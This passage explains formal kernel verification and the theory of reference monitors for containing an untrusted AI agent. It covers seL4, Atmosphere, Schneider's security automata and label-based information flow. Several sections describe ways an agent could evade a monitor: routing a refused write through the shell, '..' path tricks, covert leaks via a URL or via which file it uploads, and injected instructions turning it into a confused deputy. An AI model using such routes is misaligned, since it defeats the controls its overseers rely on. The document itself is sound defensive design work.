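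In *Hyperkernel* (2017), Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues verified a small Unix-like kernel this way. The solver checked all 50 of the kernel's system calls and other handlers in about 15 minutes. People still write the specification, which gives, for each system call, the condition that makes a request valid and the state that should follow (*BODHI*, 2026).

To make this possible, the team had to change the kernel's interface. Solvers have trouble with loops of unlimited length, so every handler had to finish within a small, fixed number of steps. In Unix, a program can ask for a second number for an open file, and the kernel searches a table for the lowest unused one, so the length of the search depends on the size of the table. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number itself, and the kernel only checks that it is unused. Under the same approach, *alloc* could not search for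 a page. The caller would have to name one, and the kernel would check a single bit.

Hyperkernel also has a second, shorter specification, which states general rules such as "a process can write to pages only owned by itself". The solver checks that the detailed specification follows these rules. This can catch an error that appears in both the code and the detailed specification. For instance, if both failed to count a new reference to a file, the code would still match the detailed specification, but the detailed specification would break the rule that the count equals the number of references.

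Hyperkernel runs on only one processor. In January 2018, the researcher who had guided the Hyperkernel paper through its final review wrote on the seL4 mailing list that full automation was an impressive achievement, but that Hyperkernel was a toy compared with seL4. The researcher had worked on seL4 and so was not neutral, but Hyperkernel's restricted interface gives the criticism some support. UNSAT's project page for Hyperkernel lists later tools that reuse or extend its methods, including Serval, which applies automated verification to other systems code, and Nickel, which checks how information flows through a system.

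### Using Rust's types

Much of the difficulty in verifying C comes from pointers. Two pointers may refer to the same memory, so a change through one can affect what a program reads through the other. Rust restricts this with its type system, a set of rules that the compiler checks. Verus, a verifier for Rust, uses these rules to settle most questions about memory, which leaves much simpler formulas for the solver. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool as a response to earlier projects that took enormous effort or gave up expressive power for automation.

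*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus to verify a kernel of about 6,000 lines that runs on several processors. Only one processor at a time may run kernel code, which avoids most of the problems that mC2 had to solve. When Atmosphere's allocator hands out a page, it includes a permission, a token that exists only in the proof. Code must hold this token to use the page, cannot copy the token, and gives it up when freeing the page.

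The team also had to prove that different parts of the kernel never use the same page for their own data. Comparing every object with every other would have overwhelmed the solver, so each part of the kernel has a specification of the set of pages it uses. The proof shows that these sets do not overlap within a part, then that they do not overlap between parts. It also shows that together the sets contain exactly the pages the allocator has assigned to the kernel, so no page is lost.

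Solvers are also weak at induction, which proofs about trees of unlimited depth usually need. Atmosphere arranges groups of processes, called containers, in such a tree. The team recorded the full path from the root to each container and kept the permissions for all containers in a single table. They could then state one rule for all containers, that the part of a container's path up to any ancestor must equal that ancestor's own path. The solver can check this without working down the tree.

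One of the team's proofs closely resembles the containment of a learned policy. In it, containers A and B are untrusted and may make any system call with any arguments, but they can communicate only with V, a small verified program. The proof shows that A and B cannot interfere with each other. The proof depends on V being correct, because V exchanges memory with both and could pass a page from one to the other.

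Two later projects address gaps in this work. Kernel proofs usually leave out the bootloader, the program that starts a system. Gordon and colleagues (2025) used Verus to prove a key property of one. *KVerus* (2026) generates proofs for Rust code automatically. People don't need to trust such a generator, because Verus rejects any proof that doesn't work.

### Translating existing C code

All these kernels were new, or their developers had adapted them for verification. Most existing system software is in C, and its developers are unlikely to rewrite it. *Spoq* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that translates unmodified C into a form that people can verify in Coq. It uses Clang, a common compiler, to turn the C code into a simpler intermediate language (LLVM), then reconstructs the loops and branches that this step removed. The tool translated over 99% of the functions the team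 tried, including code from Linux. An older translator failed on almost all the Linux code.

The user assigns each function to a layer and gives, for each loop, a quantity that decreases with every iteration, such as n − i in the allocator. Spoq then generates specifications and proofs for most functions, again in two steps. One step shows that the code matches a specification close to it, and the other connects that specification to a more abstract one. People still have to write the parts that hide how the code stores its data and the parts for very complex functions.

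Li and colleagues used Spoq to verify a hypervisor that is part of Linux, and had to write 70% less Coq code than an earlier proof of an older version required. The saving might be smaller for an unfamiliar system, since people had already worked out how to verify the older version.

A generated specification describes what the code does, including its errors. If *alloc* sometimes returned a page already in use, Spoq would produce a specification that allowed this and prove that the code met it. The proof is useful for security only if someone also proves that the specification has a desired property, such as isolation between guests. Li and colleagues proved such a property for the hypervisor.

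The methods differ in how much work they leave to people and in what has to work correctly besides the hardware:

| System | What people supply | Limits on the code | Trusted base, besides hardware and specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC2, by Gu and colleagues | Specifications and detailed proofs for every layer | A subset of C, plus assembly | Coq's proof checker, the assembler, start-up code |
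| Hyperkernel, by Nelson and colleagues | Two specifications and some facts about the kernel's data | No loops of unlimited length; one processor | The verifier and solver, the compiler, start-up code and some assembly |
| Atmosphere, by Chen and colleagues | 14,300 lines of specifications and 5,800 of proofs and hints | Rust that Verus supports; one processor in the kernel at a time | Verus and its solver, the Rust compiler, start-up code |
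| Spoq, by Li and colleagues | Layers, loop quantities and the more difficult specifications and proofs | Almost none for translation | Clang, the translator into Coq, Coq's proof checker |

Automating proofs usually enlarges the trusted base. Coq's checker only confirms that each step of a finished proof is valid, while an SMT solver is a large program whose answers people normally accept without checking. Spoq avoids this by generating proofs that Coq checks. Atmosphere relies on the solver's answers, but the whole kernel takes less than 20 seconds to verify on a laptop, so programmers can check every change as they make it.

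### From source code to machine code

A processor runs machine code, so a proof about C or Rust code applies to the running system only if the compiler preserves the code's behaviour. One way to ensure this is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program does. That proof covers only whole programs. In CertiKOS, arbitrary assembly code may call a single compiled function, with anything in memory. Gu and colleagues therefore extended CompCert and proved that the new version compiles each function correctly on its own. The proof of each C layer then carries over to its compiled assembly code, which can be linked with layers written directly in assembly.

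A verified compiler needs only one proof for all the programs it accepts, but they must be written in a language it supports. According to Li and colleagues, CompCert, one such compiler, cannot compile the Linux kernel.

The other way is to use an ordinary compiler and check its output. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) does this for a small hypervisor that isolates Linux from other software on an ARM processor. The proof first establishes memory isolation for an abstract model of the system. It then uses refinement, partly with automatic tools, to connect the model to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The check covers only that machine code, so each new version of the program needs a new check.

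Hyperkernel's proof covers only the kernel's LLVM code, a form between C and machine code, so its guarantee does not extend to the final machine code (CS523 course notes, *Hyperkernel*, 2018). LLVM also does not describe the stack, which holds data for functions that are still running, so a kernel that used too much stack space could fail despite the proof. The mC2 team used a separate tool to show that their kernel never needs more than the 4 kilobytes reserved for each thread's stack.

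Whichever method a team chooses, the proof ends at a formal description of the processor, which for mC2 is 943 lines long. The proof can extend further down if the processor's design is also proved to match that description. In 1989, William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Strother Moore and William Young described what appears to be the first joined chain of such proofs, from the design of a small processor, through an assembler and a compiler, to an application program. Separate compiler and processor proofs can each be valid yet describe the same instruction differently. Joining them prevents this, because the compiler's proof must assume the same description that the processor's design is proved to match.

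## What has been proved about real kernels, and at what cost?

Among kernels with a proof, seL4 has the longest record of real use. The Trustworthy Systems group, now at UNSW Sydney, wrote it in C and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Coq. Isabelle users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue working. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the last "sorry" was removed from the main proof on 29 July 2009. Researchers have since proved further theorems above and below the main one.

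### What each theorem means for an untrusted program

Suppose three programs run as separate processes on seL4: an agent, the monitor that checks its actions, and a program that stores the user's passwords. The agent may make any system call with any arguments.

The 2009 theorem, called functional correctness, states that the C code does only what the specification allows. No sequence of calls from the agent can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or make it jump to code an attacker has chosen, because the specification contains no such behaviour. But a specification could itself allow the agent to overwrite the monitor's memory, so researchers also proved three security properties of the specification, which carry over to the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists them as integrity, availability and confidentiality.

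Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority to do so. In seL4, authority takes the form of capabilities. If the agent holds no capability that would let it write to the monitor's memory, directly or through another program, it cannot alter the rule set.

Availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. Heiser explains that at start-up, the kernel keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and hands the rest to the first process, which shares it out. A program that wants a new thread must supply the memory for the kernel's records of that thread from its own share. An agent that creates threads in an endless loop therefore runs out of its own memory without using any of the monitor's.

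Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn another's data without authority. The agent could not read the passwords or deduce them from the results of its system calls, but it might still learn something from timing, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem applies only between domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel runs in fixed time slots, so the agent and the password program must be in different domains. Developers used to have to set these slots permanently when they compiled the kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, delivered a proved version that can switch between schedules, for example to give guests longer slots while they start.

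All these theorems are about C code. The compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines and has not been proved correct. For some processors, a separate tool therefore shows that the machine code matches the meaning that the proofs gave to the C code, which takes GCC out of the trusted base.

The security theorems also depend on who holds which capabilities. If a developer gives the agent write access to the monitor's memory, the integrity theorem does not protect the monitor. For some configurations, researchers have proved that a start-up program correctly reads a written list of capabilities and sets up the system to match. An engineer can then check complete mediation within one machine more easily, by reading the list to see whether the agent holds anything besides a channel to the monitor. The list does not describe what the agent could do through a network connection it is allowed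 to use.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations and in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, such as the boot code. The Foundation promotes seL4, but it also cites an independent result of the same kind. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, using about six years of processor time on CompCert, which has a correctness proof. CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong-code errors.

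### Effort and the size of the specification

By Heiser's count, the first proof took 11 person-years, excluding time spent on tools that other projects could reuse. It had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that this took no more effort than conventional high-assurance software, which comes with no guarantee. He concedes that the effort makes sense only for code that many systems will reuse.

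Verification also takes work after the first proof, because a change to the kernel can invalidate existing proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), UNSW researchers who want to prove that seL4 prevents leaks through timing kept breaking its correctness proofs until they rethought their approach.

Heiser cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues for the finding that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the size quadruples the effort. A layer with a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take 100 times the effort of the first seL4 proof, or 1,100 person-years. This explains why nobody has tried to prove a mainstream kernel correct in the same way.

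Splitting a layer into k equal parts that can be verified separately would reduce the effort from cn² to cn²/k, because each part takes c(n/k)². Four parts would cut 11 person-years to 2.75. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because each part needs a specification of its own interface, which increases the total size. If the total grows by a factor g, the effort becomes g²cn²/k, and splitting saves work only while g is less than √k. With four parts, doubling the total specification would cancel the whole saving. seL4 itself is hard to split because it is a microkernel, which contains only what must run in privileged mode, and those remaining functions depend heavily on one another.

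The square law is also relevant to the claim that CertiKOS took less effort to prove because of its layers. Its 37-layer kernel has about 3,000 lines, roughly 35% of seL4's size when seL4 was first proved. If specifications grow in proportion to code, the law predicts 0.35² × 11, or about 1.4 person-years, even without layers. Gu and colleagues report about 13 person-months. This rough estimate suggests that the kernel's small size could account for most of the difference in effort.

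The law is a reason to contain a learned policy with a monitor of a few hundred lines, or with several small programs that a proved kernel keeps apart. The law describes proofs from before 2015, mostly written by hand, and automation may change the constant or the law itself.

### Coverage by processor in late 2026

In March 2026, Heiser listed three gaps in the proofs. They did not cover confidentiality on 64-bit Arm or the control of processor time, and they all assumed a single processor core.

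Proofcraft announced the Arm confidentiality proof on 21 August 2026. In June it had finished the functional-correctness proof for the version of seL4 that controls processor time, but only on 64-bit RISC-V. A port to 64-bit Arm is under way. This version gives each task a budget of processor time. A network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10, so even a faulty or hostile driver cannot use more than 20% of the processor. A monitor that must act by a deadline needs this protection from an agent that never stops computing. The monitor also needs a limit on how long the kernel can spend on a system call, and Heiser's group has recently re-established such limits for some RISC-V processors.

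The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Proofcraft's later announcements, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists the proofs about machine code.

| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C | Processor-time budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | Yes | Yes, except in hypervisor mode | Yes | Design only |
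| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed | In progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Functional correctness, since June 2026 |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except an optimised path for common messages | No | No | No |

The last row matters because many servers have x86 processors. On such a server, no theorem shows that seL4 would stop an agent from changing the monitor's memory. Its support for guest operating systems on x86 is also unverified, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw there that let a malicious guest, working with the program that manages it, run code of its choice in kernel mode. Anyone who relies on seL4's proofs therefore has to check that they cover the exact configuration, including the processor, the board and options such as floating-point arithmetic.

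seL4's proofs still cover only one core. Proofcraft is extending them to a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives the third quarter of 2028 as the completion date. In the existing multicore version of seL4, all cores share one kernel, and a lock admits one core at a time. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW found that this lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, so separate copies may be faster as well as closer to what the existing proofs assume. mC2 and Atmosphere already have proofs for several processors.

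### Proofs for hypervisors

An agent that writes and runs software usually needs a full operating system such as Linux, which a hypervisor can run as a guest. On seL4, a separate unprivileged program manages each guest, so an error in that program cannot break the isolation between guests. Even if the agent controlled its entire Linux guest, it could reach a monitor outside the guest only through the channels that the designer set up.

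The August 2026 proof is important here because the 64-bit Arm configuration includes hypervisor mode. On 32-bit Arm, the hypervisor configurations have only a proof of functional correctness. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explained that the security proofs were harder because the kernel loads a guest's virtual processor into physical registers, and values can remain there after the kernel switches to another guest. The researchers needed new proof techniques to handle this. The proofs still assume that the low-level code that switches registers is correct, and the July 2026 release fixed a leak through one register that affected verified configurations.

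Another approach is to keep Linux's own hypervisor and verify a small part of it. In SeKVM, the hypervisor that Li and colleagues verified with Spoq, a small core controls access to the guests' memory. The proof of isolation covers that core but not the rest of Linux.

Neutrality, a company that joined the seL4 Foundation in 2026, is building a cloud-hosting platform called Atoll on top of seL4. The Foundation's announcement describes Atoll as formally verified, with a proof that customers' workloads are kept separate. The announcement gives no theorem or list of assumptions, and without both, nobody can compare the claim with seL4's own results.

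### LionsOS

seL4 has no file system, network software or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says that its difficulty has held back its use. His group's LionsOS supplies these services as separate programs above the kernel. It runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and other companies have begun to use it in products.

Most components in the example system that Heiser describes have fewer than 500 lines. They can be this small because each has one job and the designer decides in advance which components may communicate and how they share the machine. Mainstream systems instead use general-purpose code that has to handle every case. One LionsOS driver for an Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. If specifications grow in proportion to code, the square law implies that the Linux driver would take about 70 times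 as much effort to verify.

The kernel keeps the components apart, so engineers can verify each one separately against its interface. The virtualisers are among the most important components. They let several programs share a device while keeping the programs separate. An error in a network card's virtualiser, for example, might let an agent see another program's traffic even if the kernel worked correctly.

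This verification is unfinished. In March 2026, Heiser reported early trials with automatic tools and expected a comprehensive proof in 2027. At the September summit, his colleagues described moving components from C to Pancake, a language they designed to make verification easier. They verify Pancake programs with proof assistants and solvers, and device drivers are a main target.

Verifying a driver requires a specification of the device as well as of the code, and the manufacturer's datasheet is often wrong or incomplete. Liam Murphy of UNSW works instead from the circuit designs of an open-source chip, extracting a specification for each device and proving that the device follows it. This is impossible with a commercial device whose design is secret. The company Galois faced that problem when it verified an existing C driver for an Ethernet device, so it built its model of the device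 from an Intel datasheet. Its engineers also replaced seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications, so their result is not yet connected to the kernel's proof.

A fixed set of components suits a car or a payment terminal better than an agent that starts new programs as it works. Carrels, a prototype from UNSW, adds containers that LionsOS can create and remove while the system runs. Its developers presented its security design and preliminary performance results at the summit.

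When a driver is too complex to rewrite, LionsOS can run the unmodified Linux driver inside a guest virtual machine. The kernel prevents that driver from damaging the rest of the system, but the driver's device then depends on a whole copy of Linux. Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices.

### Proofs written by language models

The seL4 proofs are also used to test language models, since Isabelle rejects invalid proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a system called AutoReal-Prover on 660 theorems from important parts of the seL4 proofs. It proved 341 of them (51.67%), and 53.88% of those from other public Isabelle projects. On Selene, an earlier benchmark that samples 340 seL4 theorems, the best average success rate for a language model was 27.06%. The two seL4 samples differ, so comparing their success rates doesn't give an exact measure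 of progress.

A success rate of about half does not mean that the system could do half the work of proving a new kernel, because people had already stated the theorems, split the argument into manageable steps and established that each statement was true. In a new project, much of the difficulty is finding the right invariants, and many first attempts turn out to be false. Every theorem must also have a proof before the kernel counts as proved. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so some of them may have been in a model's training data.

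*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of one seL4 theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both recognised that the theorem came from seL4, but neither correctly applied *wp*, a proof command specialised for reasoning about programs. The paper's method runs each proposed step in Isabelle and discards those that lead to a false or repeated goal. *PROMISE* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 and two weaker models on a benchmark of 223 seL4 theorems. Newer models may do considerably better than any of these.

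A much larger result appeared in October 2026, for ordinary software rather than a kernel. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library on average, which is comparable to everything people have written for seL4 since the project began.

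Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since a model may write long proofs where a person would find a short one. Anthropic was also reporting on its own model. A security property can also be much easier to state than the complete behaviour of a kernel. Even so, the result suggests that writing proofs may soon stop being the main limit on the size of a verified layer. If effort still grew with the square of the specification's size, computers would do most of the work.

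People would still have to decide what to prove. A model can draft a specification, but someone who knows what the system is for has to judge whether the draft forbids the right things. A group at Kansas State University is developing agents that write component designs, specifications and code for seL4 systems, and test and verify the results. At set points in the process, people take part in the design, state and validate the properties, and audit the work.

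Someone also has to examine the code that the proofs don't cover. For seL4 version 17.0.0, released after August 2026, developers audited the unproved code in verified configurations and fixed problems in unverified ones. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic, an AI company, for reporting a number of the issues.

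## Which rules can a monitor enforce on a program it does not understand?

A verified kernel can ensure that an agent reaches files and networks only through its monitor. The guarantees the monitor can then provide depend on how its developers built it and on the kind of rule it must enforce.

### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that some of these users might be hostile and could run their own programs. He recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

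If the agent that may read only the folder "reports" can change the file that holds the rules, it can give itself access to the password folder, and the monitor will correctly apply the altered rules. If the system does not always invoke the monitor, the agent can bypass it. In the coding agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examines, for example, a write that the file tool refuses can still go through the shell. If the monitor is too large to check, it may mishandle an unusual request. On many systems ".." means the enclosing folder, so "reports/../passwords" starts with the permitted name but leads outside that folder. A monitor with tens of thousands of lines for interpreting file names might miss one such form, and nobody could test them all.

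GCOS III, an operating system of the time, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program that needed input or output had to call the supervisor. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to analyse completely, because the supervisor and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. People had also broken into GCOS III in several security exercises, so it could not protect itself either.

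Anderson warns that having teams try to break into a system cannot show that it is secure. In 1972, he knew of no team that had failed.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits for a monitor that observes one run of a program and can halt the program before its next step. A run is the sequence of steps that a program takes, and it may go on forever. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

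The monitor must judge each run without comparing it with others. If a run breaks the rule, it must do so within a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to halt it at a definite moment. No later step may undo the violation, since the program might stop before taking that step.

A rule with these features is a safety property. Let G be the set of permitted runs, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. G is a safety property if

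σ ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ G.

"Never read a file outside 'reports'" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does after the first forbidden read can undo the violation. Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can exactly enforce only safety properties. Monitors for agents usually refuse a forbidden step and let the agent continue, rather than halting it. Schneider points out that a monitor that can choose between these two responses can still enforce only safety properties.

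Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "No program waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because it cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can halt the program before it reaches the limit. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, therefore treat the original result as an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. For instance, a monitor must also be able to compute whether the steps so far break the rule.

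### A security automaton

Schneider describes each enforceable rule with a security automaton, a machine that reads a program's steps one at a time. The automaton has a set of states Q, a set of starting states Q₀ ⊆ Q, a set I of possible steps, and a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the states that may follow each state and step. When the automaton reads a step s, it replaces its set of current states Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If this union is empty, the automaton rejects the step.

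The rule "no network send after reading a secret file" needs only two states, *clean*, where the automaton starts, and *exposed*:

- δ(clean, read secret) = {exposed}
- δ(clean, any other step) = {clean}
- δ(exposed, send) = ∅
- δ(exposed, any other step) = {exposed}

The two runs below contain the same three steps in a different order.

| Step | Run A | State afterwards | Run B | State afterwards |
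|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | clean | read secret | exposed |
| 2 | read secret | exposed | write to disk | exposed |
| 3 | write to disk | exposed | send | none, so the monitor refuses |

The monitor needs to store only one fact about the past, however long the run. A developer can also run several automata side by side and allow a step only if all of them accept it, which lets people write and check a large rule set in small pieces.

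### Finishing the task and keeping the secret

"The task is eventually done" is a liveness property rather than a safety property. Any finite run can continue in a way that satisfies such a rule. An agent that has made no progress after a million steps might still finish, so the monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken the rule, and halting the agent would only ensure that the task stays undone.

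In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller act. Adding a deadline makes a rule requiring delivery enforceable but hardly more useful. If an agent must finish within 1,000 steps, a monitor can technically satisfy the rule by halting the agent after 999, even if its task is unfinished.

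The rule "outputs do not depend on the secret" is unenforceable for a different reason. Suppose a program knows a secret bit and tosses a coin to choose which bit to print. If we write the secret first and the output second, its possible runs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the output reveals nothing about the secret. A second program prints the secret itself, so its possible runs are 00 and 11. The first program can also produce both of these runs, so a monitor that observes only one run of the second program cannot tell it from the first.

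The rule therefore applies to the whole set of runs a program could produce, so whether any single run is acceptable depends on the others. Halting a program can even create a leak. If a monitor stopped the coin-tossing program whenever it was about to produce 01 or 10, every remaining output would equal the secret. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs cannot cause a violation.

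A monitor can still prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. The two-state automaton does this for network sends by blocking all of them once the agent could have learned the secret. This also blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch order from an agent that has read the salary file.

### Holding steps back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors they call edit automata, which can edit a run as well as halt it. For each state and attempted step, an edit automaton moves to a new state and either inserts a step of its own or suppresses the attempted one. To let a step through, it inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt a program, it suppresses every step from then on. To enforce a rule, it must ensure that the effects of every run obey the rule, and it must preserve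 the effects of any run that already does.

A rule might require every run that does anything to eventually write an audit entry. The run *pay, pay* breaks this rule unless an *audit* step follows. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to stop it before the first payment, which would also block runs that obey the rule. An edit automaton can hold both payments back while letting the program continue as if they had gone through. When the program writes the audit entry, the automaton releases all three steps in order. If the entry never comes, no payment takes effect, which the rule also permits.

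This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, provided that the monitor can decide whether a finite run obeys the rule and that the rule permits doing nothing. A renewal property permits an endless run exactly when it permits infinitely many of the run's beginnings, so the monitor repeatedly reaches points where it can release the steps it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the audit rule.

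A monitor that holds a program's steps until they satisfy a rule cannot enforce "the program eventually closes every file it opens." A program can obey this rule over an endless run while always opening the next file before it closes the current one. Some file is then open at every moment after the start, so the monitor would hold the program's steps forever.

The method also requires that the monitor can delay the program's steps. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Language-model agents often choose their next step based on the result of the last one, so a monitor can delay only steps whose results it can supply without carrying them out. To guarantee that a task gets done, the monitor would have to insert the steps that do it, and so would need the ability that the developer wanted a learned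 policy to provide.

### Checking or changing the program beforehand

Static analysis examines a program's text before the program runs. An analyser can decide, for example, whether a program always finishes within 100 steps by trying every input the program could read in that time. No analyser can decide for every program whether it eventually finishes. An analyser can instead enforce a stricter rule by accepting only programs that always finish within 100 steps, but it then rejects some that would have finished later.

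In the model that Hamlen and colleagues use, static analysis can enforce no rules beyond those a monitor can, because a monitor with access to the program's text could do the same check at the start. Static analysis still has the practical advantages of finding violations before the program runs and not slowing down the programs it accepts.

Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce rules that a monitor cannot. Suppose a program is allowed to list the contents of a folder, but its behaviour must not depend on whether a secret file is there. To enforce this rule directly, a monitor would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that every listing omits the file. The same change works for any such program, because one that would have ignored the file behaves as before and one that would have reacted to it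 no longer can.

Developers cannot easily rewrite a learned policy in this way. But the monitor carries out the agent's requests, so it can omit the secret file from the listings it returns. This protects the secret without changing the model, as long as no other request reveals the file.

Rewriting a program can also protect a monitor that runs inside it for speed. Schneider describes two prototypes that insert the automaton's code into a program, along with variables that only the inserted code can access. If an agent writes software, the rewriting tool would have to modify every new program before it ran, and the tool would become part of the trusted base.

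### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Designers often control access with capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that PSOS and seL4 use. A program without a capability for a file cannot make a valid request for that file, even if it knows the file's name.

This helps to prevent a mistake called the confused deputy, in which a program with more authority than its caller misuses that authority on the caller's behalf. Suppose a service converts documents for other programs and records each job in a billing log. The service is allowed to write to the log, but the agent is not. The agent sends a request to convert a document and save the result under the log's file name. On a system with access-control lists, which record who may use each file, the operating system checks whether the service has permission to write to that file. It does, so the service overwrites the log.

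With capabilities, the agent must give the service a capability for the output file. The agent has no capability for the log, and knowing the log's name does not grant access to it. The service writes through the capability it received, so it cannot damage the log by accident. Heiser argues that seL4 avoids confused deputies for this reason, while mainstream operating systems remain vulnerable because they use access-control lists.

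In seL4, the holder of a capability can derive another with the same or fewer rights, pass it on, and later revoke it. A monitor could enforce the automaton's rule by revoking the agent's network capability just before the agent reads the secret file.

An agent can itself become a confused deputy. If it holds capabilities for the user's mail and for the network, an attacker who supplies only text, such as an instruction planted in a web page, can cause the agent to use those capabilities to send the mail to a stranger. The damage is limited to what the agent's capabilities allow, so the user can reduce it by granting only those the current task needs.

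### Labels and lattices

A capability controls who can read a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Designers control that by attaching labels to the data. The method goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning, and *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents.

The labels have an order, ⊑, where a ⊑ b means b is at least as restrictive as a. For example, public ⊑ secret. When a program combines data with labels a and b, the result gets their join, a ⊔ b, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. In symbols, a ⊑ a ⊔ b and b ⊑ a ⊔ b. If a ⊑ c and b ⊑ c, then a ⊔ b ⊑ c. Labels form a lattice if any two have a join and a greatest lower bound, the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either.

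A label can have several parts. Suppose the second part records whether data came from a trusted source, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Neither (secret, trusted) nor (public, untrusted) is below the other, and their join is (secret, untrusted).

Now suppose an agent may upload only public files. The file salaries.csv has the label (secret, trusted), a downloaded page called news.html has (public, untrusted), and report.txt has (public, trusted). The agent uploads report.txt, and the monitor allows it. The agent then makes three copies:

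1. It copies salaries.csv to tmp.csv, which becomes (secret, trusted).
2. It copies tmp.csv to notes.txt, which becomes (secret, trusted).
3. It copies notes.txt and news.html together into report.txt, which becomes (secret, untrusted).

If the agent repeats its original upload command, the monitor blocks it. A rule that named only salaries.csv would have allowed the leak. A second rule could use the other half of the label to stop the agent from running anything in report.txt as a program.

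The upload rule is still a safety property, and the table of labels is the state of its automaton. With 1,000 files and four possible labels, the automaton has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which is too many to list, but a program can store the current table and update one entry at a time. The monitor also needs a record of which files each step copied, which is much harder to get when the agent runs shell commands.

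In this example, the agent copied the files without reading them. When the model reads a file, the file's contents enter its working memory. Tether gives that memory its own label, T. Each time the model reads a file, T becomes the join of T and the file's label, and anything the agent writes from memory also takes on T. The monitor cannot determine which parts of the model's output depend on the file, so it must treat all of them as dependent on it.

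An agent that has read a secret can leak information even by uploading an old file whose label is public. If it uploads red.txt when a secret bit is 1 and blue.txt when it is 0, the recipient learns the bit, although both files are public. To prevent this, the monitor must also check the label of the agent's memory before it allows an upload. Sistla and colleagues include rules about the agent's memory in their full rule set. Once the agent has read a secret, the upload rule becomes as strict as the two-state automaton. Labels are therefore most useful when the agent can move data without reading it.

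### The guarantee for a learned policy

The proof that the two-state automaton enforces its rule is short and does not mention the learned policy. Before the first step, nothing has broken the rule. After that, the monitor lets a step through only if the automaton accepts it, so the effects so far always form a sequence that the rule permits. A developer can therefore retrain or replace the model without proving anything about the monitor again.

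The argument covers only steps that the monitor observes and classifies correctly. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. Fetching a web page, for instance, reads data but also sends the page's address to a server. An agent that has read a password could request a page whose address contains the password. If the rules classify fetching only as reading, the automaton accepts the step and the password leaves the machine, even though the monitor's code has no error.

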